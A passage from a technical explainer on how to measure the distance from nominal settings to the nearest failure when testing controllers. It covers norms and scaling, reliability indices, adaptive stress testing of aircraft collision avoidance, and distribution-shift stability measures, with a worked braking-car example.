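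Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, uses logarithms to choose settings for testing robot arms that pick up and place objects. Friction ranges from 0.05 to 1.2 and object mass from 0.05 to 2 kg. For each test, the program picks a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes the friction as

μ = exp(ln 0.05 + u · (ln 1.2 − ln 0.05)).

At u = 0.5 this gives a friction of about 0.245, so half of the tests use a friction below that value, even though the arithmetic midpoint of the range is 0.625. Kim uses the formula for sampling, not for measuring distance, but the difference in u between two settings would make a reasonable distance. It equals the difference between their logarithms divided by the width of the domain on the same logarithmic scale.

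### Four ways to combine the deviations

Scaling makes the deviations comparable, but the engineer still has to combine them into one number. For k parameters, the common choices are:

| Name | Definition | What its nearest failure tends to look like |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm | the sum of all \|z_i\| | few parameters changed |
| l2 norm | the square root of the sum of all z_i² | a compromise, with the influential parameters changed most |
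| l∞ norm | the largest \|z_i\| | all parameters changed at once |
| "l0" | the number of parameters with z_i ≠ 0 | the smallest set of culprits |

The first three are p-norms, defined as the p-th root of the sum of |z_i|^p, with l∞ as the limit as p grows. The count in the last row isn't a norm, because doubling a deviation doubles any norm of it but leaves the count unchanged.

In two dimensions, the settings within a given distance of nominal form a diamond under l1, a disc under l2 and a square under l∞. The nearest failure is where this shape first touches the failure boundary as it grows from the nominal point. The diamond often touches at a corner, where only one parameter has changed. At the square's corners, both parameters have changed by the full amount.

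The count is useful for diagnosis because it doesn't depend on scaling. For the braking car, it shows that changing one parameter is enough to cause a failure. But changing friction alone and changing delay alone both have a count of 1, as does every larger change to either one, so the engineer needs one of the norms to choose between them. The count is also a poor guide to what will happen in operation, where every parameter is at least slightly off.

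Some parameters have no sensible measure of distance between their values, so we can only count whether they changed. In Kim's tests, for example, the object can be a box, a cylinder, a sphere or an irregular shape. An engineer can assign any change of shape a fixed distance, say 0.2, and add it to the distance for friction and mass. That value also has to be justified, because it determines how large a change in friction or mass counts as equal to a change of shape.

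### When the failure boundary is flat

The effect of the norm is easiest to see when the failure boundary is flat. Suppose that each unit of z_i uses up a_i units of the safety margin, and that the margin at the nominal parameters is b. Failure then begins where

a·z = a_1z_1 + a_2z_2 + … + a_kz_k = b.

The norm determines how much a deviation of size r can reduce the margin. Under l1, the parameters share a total change of r, so the most damaging deviation puts all of it on the parameter with the largest |a_i| and reduces the margin by r times that |a_i|. Under l∞, every parameter can move by r at the same time, so moving each one in its harmful direction reduces the margin by r times the sum of all |a_i|. Under l2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the reduction to r times the square root of the sum of all a_i², which a deviation reaches when its components are proportional to the a_i.

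Failure begins when the loss equals b, which gives the distance for each norm:

| Norm | Distance to the boundary | Which parameters move |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | b / (largest \|a_i\|) | only the most influential one |
| l2 | b / √(sum of a_i²) | each in proportion to its a_i |
| l∞ | b / (sum of \|a_i\|) | all by the same scaled amount |

These are three cases of one formula. For any p-norm, the distance is |b|/‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the *dual norm* of the p-norm. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, |a·z| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖z‖_p. Every point on the boundary has a·z = b, so none can be closer than |b|/‖a‖_q, and some point always attains this distance. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the nearest point has |z_i| proportional to |a_i|^(q−1), so the change increasingly concentrates on the most influential parameters as p falls towards 1.

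The norms give very different distances when there are many parameters. With a margin of 1 and 20 parameters that all have a_i = 1, the l1 distance is 1, the l2 distance is about 0.22 and the l∞ distance is 0.05. If the divisors are the nominal values, an engineer who changes one parameter at a time finds that each can be off by 100%, but the system fails if all 20 are off by 5% in the harmful direction. All three distances describe the same boundary, so a reader can't tell from "d* = 0.22" alone whether the result is good.

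### The braking car under three norms

The braking car's boundary is curved, but one can still solve the problem exactly. Let x be the fraction by which friction falls and y the fraction by which the delay rises, so that μ = 0.8(1 − x) and τ = 0.5(1 + y). The car stops after exactly 45 m when

y = 3.5 − 2.551/(1 − x).

Under l1, the engineer minimises x + y along this curve. Reducing the friction loss by one percentage point requires at least 2.55 points of extra delay, so the nearest failure changes friction alone. Under l2, the nearest point is where a line from the nominal point meets the curve at a right angle. There the change in friction is 4.65 times the change in delay. Under l∞, both changes are equal at the nearest point, and setting y = x gives x² − 4.5x + 0.949 = 0, whose relevant solution is x = 0.222.

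The engineer could instead divide by the width of each parameter's domain. Friction ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, a width of 0.8, and delay ranges from 0 to 2 s, a width of 2.0 s. The friction width happens to equal the nominal friction, so only the divisor for delay changes, from 0.5 s to 2.0 s.

| Scaling | Norm | Friction μ | Delay τ (s) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal values | l1 | 0.583 (−27%) | 0.500 (unchanged) | 0.271 |
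| Nominal values | l2 | 0.593 (−26%) | 0.528 (+5.6%) | 0.265 |
| Nominal values | l∞ | 0.623 (−22%) | 0.611 (+22%) | 0.222 |
| Domain widths | l1 | 0.800 (unchanged) | 0.974 (+95%) | 0.237 |
| Domain widths | l2 | 0.702 (−12%) | 0.796 (+59%) | 0.192 |
| Domain widths | l∞ | 0.691 (−14%) | 0.773 (+55%) | 0.136 |

All six settings lie on the boundary, with violations just beyond them. Changing one divisor switches the l1 answer from friction alone to delay alone. An engineer might therefore buy better tyres after reading the first row but a faster computer after reading the fourth.

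Scaling can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one controller fails only when friction drops by 20% or more, and another fails only when the delay rises by 50% or more. Scaled by nominal values, their distances to failure are 0.20 and 0.50, so the second controller looks more robust. Now suppose friction's domain is as wide as its nominal value, and the delay's domain is four times as wide as its nominal value. Scaled by these widths, the distances are 0.20 and 0.125, so the first controller looks more robust.

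Dividing parameter changes by domain widths also removes an advantage of nearest-failure search over worst-case search, because widening the domain changes the divisors and can change the answer. For a domain from 0.3 to 1.0 in friction and from 0.2 s to 1.5 s in delay, the l2 answer is a 17% drop in friction with a 41% rise in delay. Widening this domain to the one in the table changes the answer to a 12% drop in friction with a 59% rise in delay.

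Using the flat-boundary formula with the slope at the nominal parameters, instead of searching, overestimates the distance to failure. At those parameters, the margin is 9.49 m, and it shrinks at a rate of 25.5 m per unit of x and 10 m per unit of y. With nominal scaling, the formula gives distances of 0.372, 0.346 and 0.267 for l1, l2 and l∞, against true values of 0.271, 0.265 and 0.222. The estimates are too large because braking distance grows faster and faster as friction falls, and they make the system look safer than it is.

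The l1 answers in the table each change a single parameter because the tolerated settings in the braking example form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two of them contains only tolerated settings. Every corner of the l1 diamond changes just one parameter, and a convex region that contains all the corners contains the whole diamond. The growing diamond therefore always reaches the boundary at a corner first. When the tolerated region is convex, an engineer can find the l1 distance by raising and lowering each parameter on its own, which takes only 2k one-dimensional searches.

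With a learned controller, the nearest failure under the l1 norm may require changing more than one parameter. For example, if x and y are the fractional changes in two parameters and the controller fails only when x·y exceeds 0.01, neither change can cause a failure alone. The nearest failure then changes each parameter by 10%, and an engineer who tested them separately would miss it.

### What each norm promises

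Each choice of norm also gives a different guarantee. An l∞ distance of 0.222 means friction and delay can both be off by up to 22%, in any combination, without a failure. Engineers already state tolerances in this form. If each parameter's change is divided by its tolerance, an l∞ distance above 1 means the system is safe for every combination within tolerance. With tolerances of ±0.15 for friction and ±0.1 s for delay, the braking car has a distance of about 1.17, so it is safe within these tolerances and would remain so if both were up to about 17% wider.

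The other norms give a similar but weaker guarantee. A setting lies within an l2 distance of d* if no parameter is off by more than d*/√k, and within an l1 distance of d* if none is off by more than d*/k. From the l2 distance of 0.265, an engineer could promise only that the specification holds when both parameters are off by up to 18.7%, and from the l1 distance of 0.271, only up to 13.5%. But these norms allow a larger error in one parameter when the others are close to nominal.

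If several parameters could easily be at their worst values together, l∞ is the cautious choice. If the errors are independent, l2 is more reasonable, because l∞ tends to select a failure that requires an unlikely combination of errors, especially when there are many parameters. The l1 norm and the count of changed parameters are most useful after a failure has turned up, when someone wants a short list of causes to check.

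### The scaling behind published distances

Zhang and colleagues use what they call a normalized l2 distance in their experiments. They don't define the normalization, but two printed examples from CarRun, their simulated racing car, show what it probably was.

The nominal values are 20.0 for the turn multiplier and 0.5 for the speed multiplier. The setting (16.566, 0.409) has a reported distance of 0.190, and the setting (15.136, 0.447) has a reported distance of 0.184. If the divisors are s_1 and s_2, this gives two equations:

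(3.434/s_1)² + (0.091/s_2)² = 0.190²

(4.864/s_1)² + (0.053/s_2)² = 0.184²

The solution is about 30.2 for s_1 and 0.60 for s_2. Allowing for rounding in the printed values, divisors of exactly 30 and 0.6 also fit. These can't be the nominal values, which are 20 and 0.5. Scaling by the nominal values would give distances of 0.250 and 0.265, making the first setting nearer, but in the printed distances the second setting is nearer.

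Round numbers like 30 and 0.6 suggest that each parameter was divided by its domain width. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, provides further evidence for this, though not proof. If the parameters are scaled this way and the nominal point is at the centre, no scaled deviation can exceed 0.5, so with two parameters no distance can exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. The largest two-parameter distance in the paper is 0.71. With three parameters, the limit would be about 0.87, but some of the paper's distances reach 1.01. If domain widths were used, at least one nominal value in those experiments must be off-centre.

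If the guess is right, the reported distances depend on how wide a domain the researchers chose. Doubling the range of the turn multiplier from 30 to 60 would cut the two CarRun distances from 0.190 to 0.162 and from 0.184 to 0.120, with the same controller and settings. It is still fair to compare search methods on one system, since they share the same domain, but not to compare distances between systems. The smallest distances in the benchmark were 0.156 for CarRun and 0.020 for the lunar lander, but that doesn't mean the lander's controller is more fragile.

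Scaling can also affect where a search leads. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues used a one-level search that minimised the sum of the normalised distance and the robustness value. For the braking car with nominal scaling, this sum is 0.27 at the friction limit of 0.583. At a friction of 0.4, the distance is 0.5 and the robustness value is −16 m, so the sum is −15.5 and minimising it leads to the more distant failure. If the robustness value is measured in kilometres, it barely affects the sum, which is then lowest at the nominal parameters, and the search may find no failure. Treating the distance and the robustness value separately avoids this problem, although the distance still needs a scaling.

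### Parameters that belong together

All these distances treat the parameters as separate, but a change in one sometimes compensates for a change in another. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a cart that balances a pole, if the cart's mass and the force that pushes it change together, the l2 distance may be large even though the cart behaves much as before.

In their illustration, the nominal cart has a mass of 1 kg and a pushing force of 10 N, and the controller fails when the force is 20 N. Scaled by nominal values, that failure is at a distance of 1. A cart with a mass of 2 kg and a force of 20 N is farther away, at 1.41, but it behaves much more like the nominal cart because doubling both mass and force leaves the acceleration about the same.

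The researchers propose trying the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Here it would compare how the two systems move and ignore their parameter values, so it would treat the heavy cart with the strong push as close to nominal. But an engineer would have to decide at which states and under which actions to compare the systems. The scaling problem also returns, because the cart's state mixes metres, radians and speeds. A simpler fix for this example is to replace force and mass with force divided by mass, wherever the physics allows it.

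Parameters can also vary together because they share a cause. Cold weather might make the road slippery and also stiffen the hydraulic fluid, which lengthens the delay. A weighted distance can take this into account:

d² = (δ − δ0)ᵀ W (δ − δ0),

where W is a symmetric matrix of weights that makes d² positive for every deviation other than zero. If W has the values 1/s_i² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the ordinary scaled l2 distance. If W is the inverse of the parameters' covariance matrix, which records how much each one varies and how strongly they vary together, it is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Deviations that follow the usual pattern then count as smaller, and deviations that go against it count as larger.

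Suppose friction loss and extra delay vary by the same percentage of their nominal values, with a correlation of r. Measured in units of this common spread, the weighted distance is proportional to

√((x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²)).

With r = 0 this is the l2 norm, and the nearest failure is still a 26% drop in friction with a 5.6% rise in delay. With r = 0.8, the nearest failure is a 23% drop in friction with a 20% rise in delay, because the two changes now tend to occur together.

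The opposite correlation is also possible, for instance if the on-board computer overheats less in cold weather and so responds faster on slippery roads. With r = −0.8, the nearest failure combines a 32% drop in friction with a 23% *shorter* delay. A 27% drop in friction would cause a failure at the normal delay, but under this correlation that combination is more unusual than a larger drop with a shorter delay. The result's usefulness depends on how well the engineer knows r, since a wrong correlation can move the answer as much as a wrong scale.

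### Reporting the trade-off instead of one distance

An engineer who can't defend any exchange rate for the braking car can instead use the whole stretch of boundary between "friction −27%, delay unchanged" and "friction unchanged, delay +95%". This stretch is a *Pareto front*, a set of failure thresholds where reducing one change requires increasing the other. It doesn't depend on the divisors, because rescaling an axis never alters which of two changes to the same parameter is larger. All six answers in the table lie on this front. The failure with r = −0.8 doesn't, because lowering friction alone causes a failure with a smaller change to both parameters.

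Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this approach for unknown numbers in a specification. One example requires a vehicle's speed to stay below θ_1 and its engine speed below θ_2. They search for the combinations of limits that the system can violate, and show that these have the structure of a Pareto front. A designer can then find how much θ_2 has to rise if θ_1 falls by a given amount. Their parameters belong to the requirement and not to the physical system, so their result doesn't carry over directly to friction and delay. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, apply multi-objective reasoning to another pair of quantities with different units, a signal's robustness in space and in time.

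With two parameters the front is a curve, but with eight it is generally a seven-dimensional surface, which no realistic number of simulations can map in detail. Hoxha and colleagues also point out that their search can confirm that particular values lead to a violation, but not that the remaining values are safe. For more than two or three parameters, a practical compromise is to run the search under two or three different scalings and check whether the same parameters keep appearing in the results.

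### What to publish with d*

For other people to reproduce or compare a minimum deviation distance, a report should include:

- the list of parameters, with their units and nominal values, and the bounds of the domain
- the formula for scaling and the actual divisors, including any logarithms and weight matrix
- the norm, and the cost of changing a category if there are any
- the specification, and whether a violation had to exceed some minimum size
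- the search method and its simulation budget
- the nearest violating setting itself, in physical units.

Adding a parameter to the search can lower d* but cannot raise it, provided the existing divisors and weights stay the same. Every earlier violation is still available with the new parameter at its nominal value, and varying that parameter may reveal a closer one. A controller tested against eight parameters may therefore look worse than one tested against two simply because the test was more thorough.

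The violating setting is easy to leave out, but readers need it to convert the distance to another scale. Zhang and colleagues list only distances in their main table, although they also published their code and full results. With the setting, a reader can recalculate its distance using other divisors, but the result is only an upper limit on the new d*, because another failure may now be closer. For the braking car, the nearest l2 failure under nominal scaling has a distance of 0.260 when rescaled by the domain widths of 0.8 and 2.0 s. A new search is needed to find the nearest failure under domain-width scaling, which is at 0.192.

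## Measuring deviation by probability instead of length

An engineer who knows how friction and delay vary can compare changes in the two by dividing each change by that parameter's standard deviation, without having to invent a conversion between them. Structural engineers have measured safety this way since the 1970s. They calculate how many standard deviations the loads and material strengths must move before a structure fails, then convert that number into an estimated probability of failure.

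### The Hasofer-Lind index

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw random parameter values, simulate each draw and count the failures. Estimating a probability of 10^(−r) to within about 10% this way takes roughly 10^(r+2) simulations, according to Sudret (2012), *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification*. A one-in-a-million failure therefore requires about 100 million runs, and a detailed model of a structure can take hours per run.

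The *first-order reliability method* replaces most of these runs with a search for a single point:

1. Transform the parameters into independent standard normal variables u, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find the failure point closest to the origin. Engineers call it the *design point*, and its distance β from the origin is the *Hasofer-Lind reliability index*, which Hasofer and Lind proposed in 1974.
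3. Replace the failure boundary with a flat surface that touches it at the design point. The estimated failure probability is then Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For independent normal parameters, step 1 is ordinary scaling with the standard deviations as divisors. For correlated normal parameters, β is a Mahalanobis distance. Any other continuous distribution needs a curved transformation, u = Φ⁻¹(F(δ)), where F(δ) is the probability of a value below δ. A value that only 5% of cases exceed then always lands at u = 1.645, whatever the original distribution looked like. (Dependent parameters need a joint version of this step.)

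In these units, β is the minimum deviation distance under the l2 norm. Sudret's definition counts the boundary as failure, so the minimum exists whenever the boundary is continuous.

The closest failure point is also the most probable one because of the shape of the normal density. For k independent standard normal variables it is

(2π)^(−k/2) · exp(−‖u‖²/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António (2023), in *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem*, accordingly describe the design point as the point around which failures are most likely to occur. For normal parameters, this is true in the original units as well. A curved transformation stretches some regions and squeezes others, so for other distributions the densest failure point in physical units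 may be somewhere else.

Φ(−β) is the exact failure probability when the boundary is flat, because failure then depends only on the component of u in the direction of the design point. That component is a standard normal variable, and the system fails when it exceeds β.

### The braking car in standard deviations

Suppose the friction and delay of the braking car are independent and normally distributed around their nominal values, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.25 s. The car stops after exactly 45 m when τ = 2.25 − 1.0204/μ. Searching along this curve for the smallest distance from nominal gives the last row of the table:

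| Setting on the boundary | Friction μ | Delay τ (s) | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction alone | 0.583 | 0.500 | 2.71 |
| Delay alone | 0.800 | 0.974 | 1.90 |
| Design point | 0.731 | 0.854 | 1.66 |

At the design point, friction is 0.86 standard deviations below nominal and delay is 1.42 above. The probability density there is about 1.5 times that of the delay-only failure and ten times that of the friction-only failure. When deviations were divided by the nominal values, the nearest l2 failure was mostly a loss of friction (26%, with 5.6% more delay), but now it is mostly extra delay (71%, with 9% less friction).

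The estimated failure probability is Φ(−1.658), or 4.9%. Integrating the normal density over the whole failure region gives 5.3%. The estimate is slightly low because the tolerated settings form a convex region, so the boundary curves away from the flat surface towards the nominal side. The estimate leaves out the failures between the two.

The accuracy of the result depends on the probability model. If both standard deviations were half as large, β would double to 3.32 and the estimate would drop to about 0.05%, a hundredth of its former value. The normal model also gives the delay a 2.3% chance of being negative, although a delay cannot be negative. A lognormal delay with the original mean and standard deviation avoids this problem, moves the design point to a friction of about 0.76 and a delay of about 0.91 s, lowers β to 1.58, and raises the estimate to 5.7%.

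That is a modest change, but the two models differ much more for rare events. A delay above 1.5 s has a probability of about 3 in 100,000 under the normal model and about 1 in 200 under the lognormal one. An engineer could hardly tell from fifty measured delays which model is right.

### Rewriting the safety margin

Cornell's 1969 index divides the average safety margin by the margin's standard deviation, which engineers usually compute from the slope of the margin at the mean parameter values. Sudret explains that the Hasofer-Lind index replaced Cornell's because Cornell's result changes when someone rewrites the failure function, even if the same settings still fail.

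An engineer can express the braking car's margin in metres, as 45 m minus the stopping distance, or in friction, as the actual μ minus the μ needed to stop in time. Both margins are zero at the same settings, but Cornell's index is 1.69 for the first and 1.88 for the second, which would suggest failure probabilities of 4.5% and 3.0%. The Hasofer-Lind index is 1.66 for both, because it depends only on where the boundary lies and not on how fast the margin changes away from it. Measuring a controller's robustness in kilometres instead of metres, or capping it at a large value, therefore leaves β unchanged.

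It can still affect the program that looks for the answer. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) tested a sampling method that moves step by step towards lower margins. The test system fails if u₁ rises above 5 or u₂ falls below −4, so the nearest failure is at distance 4 and the failure probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. With straight-line margins, the method estimated this probability correctly. Breitung then rewrote the second margin as an S-shaped curve that reaches zero at the same place. The samples now moved towards the failure at distance 5, and the estimate fell to about 2.9 in 10 million, roughly a hundred times too low.

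### Curved boundaries and several design points

The first-order estimate Φ(−β) can be badly wrong when the boundary is strongly curved. Suppose a controller fails everywhere outside a ball of radius 3 around the nominal parameters. The estimate is 0.13%, however many parameters there are. The true probability is 1.1% with two parameters and 98% with twenty, since twenty independent errors rarely all stay small. If the controller instead fails only in a tiny region whose closest point is at distance 3, the true probability is far below 0.13%.

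Several failure regions can also lie at the same distance. In another of Breitung's examples, a system fails when the product u₁u₂ exceeds β²/2. This happens when both variables are large and positive or both are large and negative, so there are two design points. The boundary of each failure region curves away from its flat approximation, which reduces the region's probability, so for large β the total approaches √2 · Φ(−β) rather than 2Φ(−β). If large values of opposite sign also cause failure, there are four design points and the factor is 2√2, about 2.8.

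An engineer who stops after finding one design point would miss any others. When Breitung ran the sampling method 50 times on the system with four design points, only nine of the runs found all four. He also cites a warning by Rackwitz, another reliability researcher, that multiple design points are fairly common and that the hardest part is usually noticing them. This problem is likely to arise with a neural-network controller whose tolerance set has dents and separate pieces.

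None of this changes β as a distance. An engineer can still report that the nearest known failure is 1.66 standard deviations away, and correct the probability by sampling near the design point.

### The most likely run that ends in failure

Friction and mass stay roughly fixed during a run, but gusts, sensor noise and other drivers' actions change from moment to moment. A thirty-second run with one disturbance per second has thirty unknowns even if only one quantity varies.

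*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the problem as maximising

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T)

over the disturbances x, subject to the run ending in a failure state. Here s_t is the state at step t, and p is the disturbance model, which gives the probability density of each disturbance in that state. If the disturbances are independent standard normal variables and all runs have the same length, this is the design-point problem with a longer list of variables, because maximising the product minimises the sum of squares. Nine disturbances of one standard deviation each have a sum of 9, while a single disturbance of four has a sum of 16. The run with nine small disturbances is therefore about 33 times as likely as the run with one violent one.

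Strict satisfaction counts a controller as failing if any possible run fails. Lee and colleagues point out that in many settings failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment. Finding such a run therefore reveals little about the controller. Measuring deviation by probability helps because the likelihood of the most probable failure is still informative.

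They treat the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner picks the disturbances and tries to make the system fail. Its reward has three parts:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p(x_t \| s_t) |
| The run ends in failure | a fixed bonus R_E |
| The run ends without failure | −d, where d measures how far the run was from failure |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among failing runs the most likely one earns the highest total. The miss distance d guides the learner before it has found any failure. The bonus has to be large enough that failing runs score higher than safe ones. With a bonus of zero, a failing run with a total log-probability of −40 would score −40, while a safe run with a total of −10 and a miss distance of 20 would score −30. The reward ignores how severe a failure is, so once the learner has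 found one, it looks only for more likely ones.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state was hidden. The learner therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of setting the disturbances directly, and could return to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It explored sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs more simulations on branches that have scored well while still trying those it has explored less.

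The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not accident rates. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random simulation found no near collisions.

In one of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond. The aircraft that ACAS X had instructed to climb was by then the lower one, so it climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft failures, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X instructed all three to fly at the same climb rate. The ACAS X developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

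A second version of the method looks for runs in which one system fails and another doesn't. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed, and 39 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. The 28 runs came from 10 of those encounters, and the 39 came from 22.

All these results depend on the disturbance model. The pilots' ordinary manoeuvres came from a statistical model based on radar data. However, the simulated pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise, so the search couldn't find failures caused by a pilot ignoring an instruction or by a faulty altitude reading. The search did find sudden dives towards another aircraft, which Lee and colleagues consider rarer than the model implies because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator left out. The starting positions didn't count towards the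 likelihood, so a "most likely" failure could begin from a position that aircraft hardly ever reach.

### When the most likely failure represents the others

Studying one failure is more useful if most other failures resemble it. *Large deviations theory*, the mathematics of exponentially small probabilities, gives conditions under which the most likely way of failing accounts for a growing share of failures as failure becomes rarer. For example, if one way of failing has a probability of about e^(−t) and another about e^(−1.2t), the second is 37% as common as the first when t = 5 but only 0.005% as common when t = 50.

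Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, proves a result of this kind for financial stress tests. Once the risk factors are rescaled to match the loss threshold, nearly all scenarios that exceed a high threshold lie close to the most likely ones. As the threshold rises, the probability of a scenario lying more than any fixed distance from them shrinks exponentially.

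The theorem has two main assumptions. The tails of the risk factors' distribution must fall off fast enough, which excludes power laws, where one enormous shock can be as plausible as several large ones. The loss must also grow roughly in proportion to the risk factors when they all grow together. There may be several most likely scenarios, so a search that returns only one can leave out others that are equally likely.

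The braking car's failures aren't rare enough to cluster around the design point, though they would if the standard deviations were much smaller. In the normal model, about 13% of failures happen with better than nominal friction and a long delay, and about one in six happen with friction below 0.64. An engineer who studied only the design point would get a poor idea of both groups.

Deo's experiments also show how much the dependence between variables matters. In a simulated reinsurance network with 10 insured objects and 30 agents, he looked at losses large enough to occur in only one case in a thousand. A standard generator that had the correct distribution for every risk factor but linked them through a Gaussian dependence model produced no such loss in 100,000 samples. An engineer who measures friction and delay separately and assumes a convenient relationship between them could misplace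 the design point in the same way. However, the theorem concerns financial losses above a rising threshold, so it is only an analogy for a controller with a fixed failure boundary.

### Shifting a whole distribution

A probability model of the parameters or costs can also be wrong. One can then start from a distribution instead of nominal parameters and search for the smallest change to it that makes performance unacceptable.

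In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) define *stability* in this way. Let R be the cost of a run, P its distribution under nominal conditions and y the highest acceptable average cost. The stability of the system is

I_y(P) = the minimum of D(Q‖P) over all distributions Q whose average cost is at least y.

D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average under Q of log(q/p), where q and p are the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same outcome. It is zero if the distributions are identical, but it isn't symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance.

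For the braking car, let R be 1 if the car fails to stop in time and 0 otherwise, so that the average cost is the failure probability. It is 5.3% under the normal model. If the designer accepts anything below 10%, the cheapest harmful shift makes every failure 1.88 times as common and every success 0.95 times as common. The divergence is

0.1 · ln(0.1/0.0533) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.9467) ≈ 0.017.

Stability is also the decay rate in large deviations theory. If the nominal model is right, the probability that at least 10% of m independent stops fail is at most e^(−0.0174m). For 1,000 stops, this bound is about 3 in 100 million, so a shift of this size would be obvious, though it would be hard to notice in only ten stops.

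For a general cost, the cheapest harmful shift multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e^(λR), so expensive runs gain the most. The best λ solves a one-dimensional problem:

I_y(P) = the maximum over λ of λy − log E[e^(λR)],

where E is the average under P. An engineer can replace E with the average over recorded runs and find λ by a simple search.

This measure lets the engineer set a limit on cost instead of guessing how large a shift might be. Namkoong and colleagues used it to compare three ways of scheduling jobs on a single server: a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a simple rule based on waiting costs and service speed, and first come, first served. They set the limit at about twice the neural network's average cost.

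| Scheduler | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The neural network had the lowest average cost, but the simple rule was slightly more stable, and its lead in stability grew as the limit rose. The simple rule was also more robust when the researchers simulated five changes to the arrival and service rates. Those tests are stronger evidence than the 5% gap in the stability measure, which would not be convincing on its own.

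Estimating stability is harder for high cost limits, because the answer then depends on the most expensive runs, of which any sample contains few. Namkoong and colleagues study costs whose tail falls roughly like e^(−σR), with a shape parameter α between 0.5 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error from n runs shrinks as

n^(−1/2) if σy is below 2α, and n^(−α/(σy)) if it is above.

At σy = 4α, for example, the error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many runs instead of 100. Provably, no estimator can avoid this slowdown. For a large enough limit, an engineer may need far more simulations to measure a controller's stability than to measure its average performance.

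### Moving the data as well as reweighting it

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an outcome that is impossible under P. A stability estimate based on recorded runs can therefore only reweight those runs, not add new ones. If every recorded run has a cost below y, as can happen when a controller is tested only in easy conditions, no reweighting can raise the average cost to y, and the estimated stability is infinite.

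*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, by Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), extends the measure so that the values of the data can change too. It gives each data point a value z and a weight w, which starts at 1. Changing them to z′ and w′ costs

θ₁ · w′ · d(z′, z) + θ₂ · (the cost of changing the weight),

where d is the squared distance between the old and new input values. The weights must still average 1. The stability is the lowest average cost of a change that raises the model's error to a chosen level.

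The constants θ₁ and θ₂ set the relative penalties for moving values and changing their weights. If θ₁ is infinite, no value can move, and a suitable penalty on weight changes gives the measure of Namkoong and colleagues. If θ₂ is infinite, only the values can change. Blanchet and colleagues illustrate this with 200 points in two classes and a simple classifier. When they allowed only reweighting, a few points near the classifier's boundary received enormous weights. When they allowed only movement, many points moved a long way. When they allowed both, with equal constants, the changes were moderate.

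The choice of constants can change which of two models appears more stable. On an income-prediction task, when changes in values were lightly penalized, a model trained on deliberately distorted inputs was more stable than one trained to concentrate on its worst errors. The order reversed when reweighting was lightly penalized. Both were more stable than a model with standard training. A probability-based distance therefore doesn't always remove the scaling problem. Here, the engineer still has to decide how heavily to penalize a faulty measurement relative to a change in how often each case occurs.

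### Comparing how two systems move

The cost of moving data in this measure comes from *optimal transport*, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as future work for comparing how two systems move. Its simplest form is

W(P, Q) = the minimum average of ‖X − Y‖,

where X has distribution P, Y has distribution Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. Here P and Q would be the distributions of the next state in the nominal system and in the changed one, for a given state s and action a.

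The Kullback-Leibler divergence suits this comparison badly because many simulators are deterministic. Suppose the braking car's simulator advances in steps of 0.1 s. While braking, the car loses 0.784 m/s per step at a friction of 0.8 and 0.686 m/s at a friction of 0.7. Without noise, the two next speeds always differ, so the divergence is infinite. It would also be infinite between frictions of 0.8 and 0.799. If each speed has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the divergence between frictions of 0.8 and 0.7 is about 1.9, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s it is about 48. The Wasserstein distance in speed between these two frictions is 0.098 m/s in all three cases.

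To get one number for the whole system, an engineer has to combine the distances from many states and actions. One option is to take the largest:

D(δ, δ0) = the maximum over s and a of W(P_δ(· | s, a), P_δ0(· | s, a)),

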